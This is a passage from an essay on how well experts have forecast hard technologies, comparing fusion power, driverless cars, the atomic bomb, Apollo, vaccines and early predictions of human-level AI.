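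The paper acknowledges that a fully systematic search was not possible, so it may have missed relevant publications. It also acknowledges that such statements often reflect bias and opinion more than scientific assessment. It treats a quoted joke as evidence of the writer's mood, because a writer can choose which number to quote. That is a fair way to study mood, but it doesn't produce forecasts that anyone could score.

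Peter Turchi, a plasma physicist with sixty years in the field, recalls in *Fusion power's future* (2022) that the expected wait for a reactor grew as the research programmes aged. It was ten years when the programmes were ten years old, twenty after twenty years and thirty after thirty, and a commercially viable reactor might now be more than fifty years off. This is one man's recollection of countless briefings, and it conflicts with the review, in which the wait has shortened since about 2006. It does fit the longer history better than a constant thirty years would, since people in the 1950s expected fusion fairly soon.

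Forecasters can reason well and still keep moving the date back, because each year without a solution is evidence about how hard the problem is. Turchi's explanation is that predictions about a technology in its exploratory stage rely on enthusiasm because hard facts are lacking. He points out that people once told the same thirty-year joke about electric rocket propulsion, which now drives hundreds of spacecraft. Engineers could build and test electric thrusters quickly and often, so they could measure their rate of progress. A useful fusion experiment may cost too much and take too long for that. Turchi's comparison is a good one, though he works for Compact Fusion Systems and so has a stake in the idea that small machines are the answer.

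### Was it only a matter of money?

Many fusion researchers say that progress toward fusion power has always depended on funding rather than the passage of time. Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion research centre, makes this case in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*. The energy crisis of the 1970s brought a surge of funding, but oil prices fell, budgets collapsed in the late 1980s, and the programme stagnated for twenty years because nobody was investing enough to solve all the necessary problems.

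There is unusually good documentary evidence for this explanation. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan for magnetic fusion that projected progress at five levels of spending. At the highest level that would still be useful, a demonstration power plant would run in 1990. An aggressive programme would reach that point in 1998, and a moderately growing one in 2005. At the lowest level, with roughly constant spending, the planners thought practical fusion might never come.

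In 1980 Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration plant around the end of the century, but it did not provide the money needed. The annual budget for magnetic fusion peaked at about $470 million in 1984 and fell to about $230 million by 1997. After inflation, the 1997 budget was less than a third of the 1977 level and well below the lowest funding path in the plan. The dates of 1990, 1998 and 2005 were therefore never tested, and neither was the Lexington Project's date for nuclear flight.

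Some steps were funded, however, and those are a better test. Princeton's Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, a doughnut-shaped magnetic machine, started up in 1982 with the aim of producing as much fusion power as its heating consumed. Its best result, in 1994, was a little over a quarter of that. The National Ignition Facility cost about $3.5 billion, and its managers planned to reach ignition by the autumn of 2012. They had the building, the lasers and the staff, but reached it ten years late. ITER's partners signed their agreement in 2006 and expected first plasma in 2016. In 2024, its managers announced a new schedule, with research starting in 2034 on a more complete machine and deuterium-tritium operation in 2039. The start had slipped by 18 years in the 18 years since the agreement. ITER's problems have been more with manufacturing and management than with physics, and it has certainly not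 been short of money.

Underfunding probably delayed fusion by decades, since the United States cancelled or never built machines that would have exposed the next set of problems. But funded projects also missed their dates, so more money would not have made the 1976 dates reliable. Paz-Soldan himself writes that necessary problems remained to be solved, and a larger budget would have funded more attempts at them without guaranteeing solutions.

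There will soon be a better test of the argument. TechSpot reports that fusion startups raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

### Two companies with dates to meet

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is building SPARC, a magnetic machine designed to get more energy from fusion than it takes to sustain the plasma (Q>1). In 2021 the company expected to have SPARC running in 2025. It now aims for 2027, according to UA.News' *CFS to receive $85 million for fusion energy chips*.

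The company has tried to reduce the project to a single breakthrough. Writing on its behalf in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026) says the design needs no enormous innovation apart from its magnets, which use a newer kind of superconductor to produce very strong fields. Outside physicists had doubted that anyone could build them. Commonwealth started with the magnets, testing a large prototype in 2021 and a second type in 2024, and has since tested thirteen production magnets that behave almost identically. It also designed SPARC to exceed Q=10, so the machine could fall far short of that and still pass Q=1. The company has two possible routes as well, running the magnets at full strength with a calmer plasma or at lower strength with a hotter-edged, higher-pressure one.

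The company building SPARC is advertising its own machine, but it completed the hardest step before naming a date, which the nuclear aircraft's sponsors did not do. However, SPARC will not generate electricity, and the power station meant to follow it still needs reactor walls and a supply of tritium.

Helion, a company in Washington State backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, has named much earlier dates. Its machine fires two rings of plasma together and squeezes them with magnets. As the plasma expands, it pushes back on the magnetic field and drives a current, so the machine needs no steam turbine. In 2015 its chief executive, David Kirtley, expected "scientific net energy gain" within three years. Popular Science's *Microsoft thinks this startup can deliver on nuclear fusion by 2028* reports that when asked in 2023 whether Helion had achieved this, a representative declined to answer but said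 the early timeline had assumed faster fundraising.

Helion then raised $500 million in 2021 and said that its next prototype, Polaris, would demonstrate net electricity, meaning it would generate more than it consumed, as soon as 2024. In July 2025 a spokesperson told reporters that Polaris would demonstrate electricity by the end of that year, according to S&P Global's *Helion Energy breaks ground on fusion power plant* (2025). Helion had dropped the term "net electricity", which its web page *Converting fusion energy into electricity* says did not fit the prototype's commercial aims and was not as clear as intended. Polaris now only has to turn some fusion energy into electricity, and the page still describes this as something it will do.

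Helion has similarly weakened its promise for its first power station, Orion, while barely changing the date. When construction began, Helion (2025) said it was on track to deliver electricity to Microsoft by 2028. Its current page, *The world's first fusion power plant*, promises "initial operations beginning in 2028". Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, noticed the change and found that the company does not define initial operations. Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference that summer that "in no universe" would Orion reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* gives 2029 for electricity on the grid, but in October UA.News' *Helion receives $175M for semiconductors and $50M in investment* still gave 2028 as the target for supplying Microsoft.

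Helion has made progress, announcing a plasma temperature of 150 million °C in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). But two papers published in 2026 challenge the physics of its design. Timothée Nicolas, a French plasma physicist, calculates that a machine like Helion's Polaris probably could not produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Karl Lackner, a German plasma physicist, doubts that the fuel nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them, as the design requires. Helion replies that it recovers electricity far more efficiently than older estimates assume, and that it finishes each pulse before the nuclei cool.

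Efficiency matters so much because the machine's useful output is the small difference between the electricity it recovers and the large pulse it puts in. Kirtley has said that power electronics lose 5% to 10% of the electricity that passes through them, and that halving the loss could double a fusion system's output. If so, modest errors in Helion's estimates could eliminate that output. Helion is developing better electronics, but they will not be ready for Orion's launch.

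Helion also has strong reasons to keep the date. GeekWire reports that it faces financial penalties if it misses the Microsoft deadline, and investors like to see a route to revenue. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, has less at stake in any one date. He is confident that by the late 2030s a pilot plant could produce more electricity than it consumes. He thinks early plants would then need about ten years of testing, which puts a commercial reactor around the middle of the century.

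### Driverless cars: the companies and the sceptic

Executives made their promises about driverless cars over a much shorter period, and most of the dates have passed.

| Company and year | Promise | What had happened by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a ride-hailing service in 2021 | No such service; the venture Ford had backed closed in 2022 |
| Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in driverless cars by 2021 | Human drivers still gave nearly all of them |
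| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging passengers in 2022; GM disbanded it in 2024 |
| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar taxis within two years of production | About 1,500 in May 2025 |
| Tesla, 2019 | More than a million driverless taxis in 2020 | A few dozen cars in Austin, with a safety monitor on paid rides |

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked on AI since 1976, thought at the time that such promises were absurd. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions of his own, and he has scored them every New Year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also includes a chart of twenty predictions by car and technology executives. Eighteen were due by 2025, and he finds that none has come true. He picked the twenty himself to show how strong the hype had been, so they are not a fair sample of what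 the industry believed. Still, selection alone does not easily explain eighteen misses out of eighteen, since the predictions came from major executives with the best information.

Most of Brooks's predictions take the form "no earlier than". He predicted that a driverless taxi service with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours would come no earlier than 2022 (Brooks, 2019), although his latest table gives 2021. He expected such services in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities no earlier than 2028, and one that picked people up and dropped them off wherever they liked, even in part of a single major city, no earlier than 2032.

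That last date was too late. By the end of 2024, eight years ahead of his prediction, Waymo was running a service in San Francisco that Brooks concedes "looks and feels like this". He declines to mark himself simply wrong, because Waymo's cars can call on remote staff when they get stuck. His earlier writing gives him some support, since in January 2019 he had already defined driverless as having no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". But by his own account the remote staff give high-level instructions and do not drive the cars. A passenger can hire a car with nobody in it, and most people in 2018 would have called that driverless.

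He also got the order wrong. He expected dozens of cities to have something like a driverless bus-stop service before any city had one that went nearly anywhere. Waymo started with the harder service, taking passengers nearly anywhere in a few cities. In August 2025 it had an estimated fleet of about 1,800 vehicles. By January 2026 it operated in five American cities and planned to add five more that year. It would then have to grow from ten cities to fifty in 2027 to beat Brooks's date for fifty. Amazon's Zoox was giving free rides in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco.

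Brooks did far better than the executives, though his method made that easier. Slow progress cannot disprove a forecast of "no earlier than 2032". Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every new technology would have a perfect score until one of them arrived. Brooks recognizes the problem in at least one case. He predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American sales no earlier than 2027, and he calls that way too optimistic even though the prediction looks certain to come out right, with the share below 8.5% for 2025 to date.

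### Why the last few miles took so long

Driverless cars had passed their first demonstration long before any of these promises. In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University rode 2,800 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan whose computer did about 98% of the steering, while they worked the accelerator and brake. A taxi that needs a person to steer for the other 2% of the journey still needs a driver. Waymo opened a service without drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020, twenty-five years later.

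The remaining 2% is hard because it consists of many different rare situations. Brooks describes one from November 2025, when a delivery truck stopped on his steep San Francisco street with a nine-foot load sticking out from its tail lift. An empty Waymo coming downhill tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked at the car until it backed off, but it tried twice more. A human driver would have realised that the truck was going to leave uphill, and would have turned round. The car eventually did turn and drive away, presumably after a remote worker had told it where to go. Engineers could teach a car about loads sticking out from tail lifts, but that would do little to help it with other rare situations.

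Safety also takes a long time to prove because fatal crashes are rare. There is roughly one death for every 80 million miles driven on American roads. A driverless fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have about a 5% chance of covering 240 million miles without a death. Its owner would therefore need about that many miles without a death to be 95% confident that the fleet was safer, and a substantial change to the software weakens the evidence from earlier miles. A demonstration drive of a few thousand miles provides almost no evidence of safety. A single accident can also end a business. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian who had just been hit by another car. Cruise was not entirely open about its safety problems, and GM suspended the service within weeks.

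Waymo avoided part of the problem by choosing cities with little or no snow and keeping people available to help the cars. The companies don't publish how often their cars need help, but Brooks reports that it is believed to be every few miles. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger has left open. These measures let Waymo offer a taxi service years before its cars could operate without human help, which is why Brooks and the company's admirers disagree about whether the forecast came true.

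Remote help works best when cars get into trouble one at a time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, sometimes after asking a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions until the company suspended the service. The same procedure had worked in smaller power cuts, but the fleet had since grown, and no earlier test had combined a fleet that size with such a large cut.

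Three days later Waymo was already changing the software across its fleet. This is the quick repetition that Turchi credits for electric rockets, and it helps explain why driverless taxis arrived within several years of their promised dates while fusion power still has not. A car meets hundreds of situations a day, and engineers can apply a lesson from one car to the whole fleet. If ITER keeps to its present schedule, its engineers will have waited thirty-three years from the signing of the agreement to test their machine with the fuel that most fusion power stations would use.

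## Projects that met their dates or beat them

Some very hard projects have finished about when people predicted, or sooner. The United States built an atomic bomb within the three or four years its scientists had estimated, landed people on the Moon before President Kennedy's deadline, and had COVID-19 vaccines sooner than most vaccine experts expected. Needing several breakthroughs therefore does not seem to be enough, by itself, to make a forecast badly wrong.

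### The atomic bomb

Uranium-235 can sustain an explosive chain reaction, but it makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. It is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers have to separate it physically. The MAUD Committee (1941), a secret group of British scientists, concluded that about 25 pounds of it would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and recommended separating the uranium-235 by passing a uranium gas through very fine gauze. Industrial engineers estimated that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, assuming "no major difficulty of an entirely unforeseen character". Inside the bomb, a gun would fire two pieces of uranium together, and a weapons specialist expected to work out the method in one or two months.

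Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, then asked a committee of American scientists to evaluate the US programme, partly to check the British results, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office. In November 1941 the National Academy of Sciences (1941) gave a longer estimate, saying that the country might have bombs in significant quantity within three or four years if it made every possible effort.

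The first test explosion was on 16 July 1945, and a uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later. The British date was about a year and a half too early, but the committee had warned that any considerable delay in starting would delay the bomb by the same amount, and the Americans did not decide to build their main factories until December 1942. The American estimate was right if the three bombs exploded by August 1945 count as a significant quantity.

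When the Americans made that estimate, they could say only that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and nobody had separated uranium in bulk or run a chain reaction. The MAUD Committee regarded the separation as fairly ordinary chemical engineering, so it is debatable how many of these problems needed breakthroughs. But the project also had to manufacture plutonium, which is not found in useful amounts in nature, and invent a new kind of bomb for it. The work as a whole is hard to describe as more money spent on a known method.

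The Americans protected their date by paying for several solutions at once. Bush's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942) describes three methods of making bomb material, down from four. Bush had hoped to be down to one or two by then, but did not think it safe to cut any more. Two of the three separated uranium, either by gas diffusion, as the British had recommended, or by bending beams of charged atoms with magnets. The third made plutonium in a reactor. Groves recalled in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that the project's leaders had expected at least one method to fail, but none did.

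The Manhattan Project's planners were poor judges of which method of separating uranium would do best. In 1941 the National Academy of Sciences named two methods that seemed definitely adequate, and one was the centrifuge. Thirteen months later Vannevar Bush reported that the project had cut the centrifuge back to limited research. A committee of industrial engineers then judged that diffusion had the best overall chance, and that the magnetic method was impractical unless each unit could produce about five times as much. Yet by April 1945 the magnetic plant had produced all the project's bomb-grade uranium, while workers were still finishing parts of the diffusion plant. If the project had backed only diffusion, it would probably have missed its date.

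The weapon also had two designs. The gun design would not work with plutonium, which gives off stray neutrons that would start a weak explosion before the pieces had fully come together. Plutonium needed implosion, in which high explosives squeeze a ball of metal until it is dense enough to explode. In April 1945 Groves admitted that because of scientific difficulties, there was no longer any hope of an implosion bomb that spring. But he expected the uranium gun bomb to be ready by about 1 August, so the United States would have had a bomb that summer even if implosion had failed.

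Bush also conveyed the uncertainty of his forecast unusually well, though he gave no percentages. He wrote in December 1942 that there was an extremely small chance of producing a bomb a month by June 1944, a somewhat better chance by January 1945 and a good chance by the middle of 1945. The bombs arrived a few weeks after the last of these dates. His cost estimate was much worse, at around $400 million for the whole programme, which cost about $2 billion.

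### The Moon landing

In May 1959, NASA's planners could not agree whether to aim to land on the Moon or only to fly around it, according to NASA's *Minutes of Meeting of Research Steering Committee on Manned Space Flight* (1959). On 25 May 1961, Kennedy announced that the United States would land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969.

Kennedy's date was a target, but officials had made several forecasts in the preceding months. The President's Science Advisory Committee's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Man-in-Space* (1960) gave the most cautious one. A NASA committee under the engineer George Low was more optimistic. Vice President Lyndon Johnson's *Evaluation of Space Program* (1961) and a NASA task group's *A Feasible Approach for an Early Manned Lunar Landing* gave the most optimistic forecasts.

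| When | Who | Forecast for a first landing | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1960 | President's science advisers | about 1975 | about 6 years too late |
| Early 1961 | Low's committee | 1968 to 1971 | none |
| April 1961 | Johnson | 1966 or 1967 | 2 to 3 years too early |
| From May 1961 | NASA task group | 1967 | about 2 years too early |

The forecast date moved by about eight years in five months, and no breakthrough in rocketry explains the change. The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth that April. His flight settled some medical questions, but its main effect was political. The science advisers had assumed that a Moon rocket would come seven years after the smaller Saturn rocket. After Gagarin's flight, forecasters could assume that the government would pay for faster development.

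Several problems remained unsolved. Low's committee thought the most serious unknowns were the effects of weightlessness and radiation on the crew. When it wrote, nobody had been weightless for more than about a minute. Engineers also knew too little about the Moon's surface to design landing gear, and nobody had joined two spacecraft in orbit. One NASA history says that in May 1961 the agency was not exactly sure how to do the mission.

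But even if weightlessness or radiation had proved dangerous, the trip would probably still have been possible with a heavier spacecraft. Engineers could have spun the craft to imitate gravity, or added shielding. They would then have needed a bigger rocket or more launches, and the committee had allowed for both. Physicists had understood orbits for centuries, and the main engines were already under development. The designers of the nuclear aircraft had no such fallback, because a heavier shield required a more powerful reactor.

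A forecaster in 1960 could also have been right about the date of the Moon landing without knowing the method. The President's Science Advisory Committee described three ways to reach the Moon: a giant chemical rocket, a similar rocket with a nuclear upper stage, and a spacecraft fuelled or assembled in Earth orbit. NASA instead put a spacecraft into orbit around the Moon and sent a small lander down from there. NASA compared the main options largely on paper and then built one, whereas the bomb's makers had to build several factories to find out what would work.

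Much of Apollo was engineering on known principles, so it is only weak evidence that people can predict breakthroughs. It does show that extra money can keep a project on schedule. Low's committee got the date right but expected the programme to cost about $7 billion over ten years, and it cost about $25 billion. As with the bomb, the forecasters underestimated the work, and the government spent more instead of taking longer.

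### Two vaccines

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, the virus now called HIV. She hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years", according to the text of her statement in McGinnis (1984), *Letter from K M McGinnis to colleagues*. Journalists had doubts at the time, including Judith Randal, who answered "Not so fast" in her column in MIT Technology Review.

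The claim grew stronger as people repeated it. A government briefing paper from the same day, *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), dropped the word "hope" and said that a vaccine should be ready for clinical testing within two years. NZPA-Reuter's *Researchers claim A.I.D.S. breakthrough* reported that researchers thought a vaccine might be developed in that time. Forty years later there was still no approved HIV vaccine, and *The Cause of Aids* (Apple, 2024) called Heckler "woefully wrong".

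But Heckler had forecast the start of testing, and American researchers began their first human trial of an HIV vaccine in 1987. Taken literally, her forecast missed by little more than a year. She judged herself more harshly in an interview quoted on a National History Day website, calling the two-year figure "totally incorrect" and recalling that it had come from Robert Gallo, the scientist whose laboratory had made the announcement possible. Anyone scoring the forecast has to choose between her literal wording and what most people understood her to mean.

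Forecasters expected COVID-19 vaccines to take longer than they did. Vaccines usually take 10 to 15 years to develop, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*, and even the accelerated Ebola vaccine took five, according to *Fighting the War Against COVID-19 via Cell-Based Regenerative Medicine*. In June and early July 2020, researchers at McGill University asked 28 vaccine experts for their best guess and their soonest and latest plausible dates for three milestones. *McGill-CMU Study* (Kish, 2020) reported the typical answers, and *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022) later compared them with what happened.

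| Milestone in the US or Canada | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trial with at least 5,000 people reports results | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | November 2020 |
| Vaccine available to people at highest risk | February 2021 | March or April 2021 | December 2021 | December 2020 |
| Vaccine available to the general public | June 2021 | September or October 2021 | July 2022 | Late spring 2021 |

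All three milestones came before the typical expert's soonest date. The experts were forecasting only a year or so ahead, in their own field, with three vaccines already in the last stage of testing. American officials, who had been promising a vaccine for early 2021, came closer. Officials promoting a programme are usually less reliable forecasters than independent experts, but here the experts were too cautious, perhaps because they relied on how long earlier vaccines had taken.

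Much of the science behind the COVID-19 vaccines existed before the pandemic. Researchers had already made experimental vaccines against SARS and MERS, diseases caused by related viruses. They knew that the spike protein on the virus's surface was a good target, and had learned from MERS how to hold it in the shape that antibodies need to recognise. They had also spent years developing messenger RNA vaccines, which give cells instructions for making a viral protein. Regulators had not yet approved one, so success was uncertain. But most people who caught COVID-19 recovered, which was good evidence that the immune system could defeat the virus if a vaccine prepared it.

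By 1984 scientists had isolated HIV and could test blood for it, but they had no comparable evidence that immunity was possible. The virus attacks the T-cells that help organise the immune response, inserts its genes into the patient's cells and mutates very quickly. A vaccine would have to produce a better defence than almost any patient develops naturally, and nobody knew how to do that.

Developers also had more chances with COVID-19. By the time of the survey, 22 candidates were in human trials, using several technologies. The experts thought there was a 40% chance that the first large trial would fail to show its vaccine worked, but many other candidates would have remained. Having many candidates helps less when they all depend on the same missing knowledge. Researchers have tried many HIV vaccines since 1987, with large budgets for much of that time, but none has worked well enough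 for approval.

### Rutherford, Fermi and Wright

Atomic energy and flight both arrived sooner than experts had predicted. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord recounts that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading expert on the atom, called harnessing atomic energy "moonshine". The next morning the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. In 1939 Enrico Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and within four years Fermi was running one. Ord also cites Wilbur Wright's forecast that flight was fifty years away.

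Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, had already used the same examples in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Both conclude that people should not rely for their safety on experts who say that a technology is impossible or far off. Yudkowsky adds that outsiders are even easier to surprise. Fermi could foresee the first reactor months ahead, but people who knew nothing of the work probably still thought it was fifty years away when it was already running in Chicago.

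Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, agrees with much of this conclusion but thinks the examples are weaker evidence than they look. Rutherford's dismissal annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to do what Rutherford had dismissed, so it was no coincidence that Szilard had his idea the next day. Aird thinks this makes the error less surprising. One reader objected that it makes technology look even harder to predict, since Rutherford could hardly have expected to provoke the discovery. The reader seems right, because Rutherford's forecast was still wrong even if it helped cause its own failure. A better defence, which Ord mentions in a footnote, is that Rutherford may have foreseen a weapon and wanted to discourage people from pursuing it, in which case he was not giving his real opinion.

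When someone asked Fermi what he meant by calling a chain reaction a "remote possibility", he said 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi said that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Aird points out that Fermi may still have been well calibrated. Another reader answered that Fermi still thought a chain reaction unlikely less than four years before he built one, so he must have lacked most of the information he needed. Both can be right, since a 10% estimate can be reasonable on poor information. Fermi's clearer mistake was to say "remote possibility" instead of 10%.

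The only evidence for Wright's forecast is his own recollection seven years later. Aird suggests that Wright may have invented the story, misremembered it, or made the forecast in frustration without really believing it. The comment was also private, and the brothers went on building aircraft. The error therefore deserves less weight than its size suggests.

Aird also doubts that we can learn much about other technologies from outsiders' surprise at the bomb, because governments kept the work unusually secret. But Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union all had programmes, so the idea had spread further than Yudkowsky implies. The MAUD Committee warned that its approach would probably occur to any capable physicist. Secrecy also distorts the historical record, because someone collecting published forecasts in 1943 would have found Rutherford's and missed the much better ones that American officials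 had kept secret.

### What the successes had in common

The atomic bomb and the COVID-19 vaccines had four advantages: scientists understood the basic principle, developers pursued several routes at once, governments spent heavily, and the aim stayed the same. Apollo had the same advantages, except that NASA developed only one of its possible routes.

Some of the failures had several of these advantages too. The nuclear aircraft had a billion dollars and two routes, but its aim kept changing. The search for an HIV vaccine has had a fixed aim, many routes and, for decades, plenty of money, but it has lacked a known way to produce lasting protection. This suggests that the other advantages can do little until someone makes the central discovery.

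The successful projects also had room for error. The MAUD Committee expected the bomb's gun to weigh no more than a ton. The Hiroshima bomb weighed more than four tons, and an aircraft could still carry it. An error of that size in the weight of a nuclear aircraft's shield would have kept the aircraft on the ground. For the bomb project to succeed, only one pairing of bomb material and weapon design had to work, while a nuclear aircraft needed its reactor, shield and engines to work together.

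These cases are weak evidence about long-range forecasts, because most of the dates were less than ten years away. The National Academy of Sciences looked three or four years ahead, and Low's committee seven to ten. The forecast of a Moon landing in 1975 had the longest range of the four and was the least accurate. The good forecasts of the bomb also came after the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938. Anyone forecasting the bomb's date in 1930 would have had to predict that discovery as well, and Rutherford's remark shows how wrong even the best-informed person could be without it.

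Three successes are also too few to show which advantage mattered most, especially since all three had nearly the same ones. War, rivalry with the Soviet Union and a pandemic made governments willing to spend almost any amount, and few technologies are likely to get such funding. People also remember these projects because they worked, so a list of them has the same selection bias as a list of famous failures.

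## Human-level AI, from 1956 to 2026

Researchers have been forecasting human-level AI for about seventy years. Some of the forecasts come from surveys whose organisers chose the respondents before anyone knew who would be right, so the record is fairer than a list of famous successes. The earliest forecasts expected human-level AI far too soon, while recent ones have mostly expected progress too late, at least on the parts of the problem that AI has already solved.

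Human-level AI here means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Forecasters have used many other definitions, from matching an average adult to doing every task more cheaply than a person, so two forecasts decades apart may be about different milestones.

### The founders' dates

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed the workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a field the following summer. They planned for ten people to spend two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They promised only a significant advance on one or more of these problems and gave no date for human-level AI, although people sometimes describe the proposal as a plan to solve AI in a summer. They based it on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine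 to simulate it.

Forecasts with dates soon followed. Muehlhauser (2016), writing for Open Philanthropy, tracked down many of them in their original context. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's pioneers, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a really useful artificial brain would probably be built within a century. If so, he estimated that it would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. He expected people to have such a machine design a better one, starting an "explosion" in which machines took over all the problems of science. In 1962 he guessed that this would happen in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years, which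 was 16 years later than his 1962 guess.

Good reasoned that evolution had taken billions of years to produce a baby, but that only a million of those years had been spent in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine matching a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and one matching a baby Newton's would cost only slightly more than the ordinary baby machine.

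Other pioneers believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human thought. Some also expected to learn how people think within a few years. Both beliefs reduced many unsolved problems to one or two. Chess turned out to require very little of what people use to hold a conversation or tidy a room, so progress in chess was a poor guide to progress on the other problems.

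Simon's best-known forecast, from 1960, was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Taken literally, this was wrong, since no machine could do all human work in 1980. But Muehlhauser points out that Simon went on to list work in which people would keep an economic advantage, including operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. So Simon was not predicting that machines would do everything more cheaply than people, which is the test that recent surveys use.

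Minsky may never have made his most notorious forecast. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied it as soon as he saw the article, wrote a long rebuttal, and later said that Darrach had made the quotation up. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about and gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

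None of this proves that Minsky never said it. He later recalled sharing McCarthy's view that AI would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him saying so dates from 1981. The quotation is too doubtful to score. Minsky still made a forecast that failed, because he certainly wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A generation is usually 25 or 30 years, and the problem was still unsolved at the end of the 1990s.

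By 1977 McCarthy was saying that the field needed "conceptual breakthroughs". He wanted "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and expected the work to take five to 500 years. That range is so wide that it could hardly turn out wrong. But he had recognised what the earlier forecasts left out, that a large budget would not help much until somebody had the right ideas.

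### The first survey, and a collection of predictions

The pioneers were more optimistic than most of their profession. In a 1972 survey, published the next year, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years (figures are rounded).

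The most common answer in Michie's survey was "more than 50 years", which was right, since human-level AI did not exist by 2022. That answer was easy to get right because it had no upper limit. The median respondent chose 20 to 50 years, and so expected human-level AI before 2022. This was too early, though by much less than Simon's or Good's forecasts. Michie seems not to have asked how confident respondents were, so nobody can check their calibration.

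The Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had gathered predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used them in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), reducing each of the 95 usable predictions to a single year. More than a third put human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years after the forecaster was writing, whether that was in the 1960s or the 2000s.

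Armstrong and Sotala compared the predicted dates for AI with how long each forecaster could expect to live, and found no tendency for the dates to fall shortly before the forecaster's expected death. This counts against the popular theory that people predict AI just in time to benefit from it themselves. The theory may fit Minsky, who wrote in 1961, aged 33, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and who died in 2016. But the preference for about twenty years seems to have another cause, perhaps that twenty years is close enough to be interesting and far enough away that nobody will hold the forecaster to it.

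Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, noticed that the published data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and they agreed with her correction. The study therefore does not show whether experts did better or worse than others.

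Collections like this are also less varied than their size suggests. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one of them came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People within each group probably influenced one another, or at least answered similar questions in similar circumstances.

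After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as likely to arrive within the next couple of decades. Investors became excited again in the early 1980s, but mostly about expert systems, programs that do a narrow commercial job such as configuring computer orders. As Muehlhauser reads this history, the field was badly over-optimistic about human-level AI only once, between 1956 and 1973, and researchers remembered it. He studied the history partly because people were citing past hype as a reason to discount current forecasts. Applying that discount to inaccurate 2016 forecasts about mathematics would have made them even less accurate.

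### When the forecasts became too slow

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, by Grace and colleagues, reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median forecast for AI matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, was around 2050. The median forecast for AI proving theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish was around 2066.

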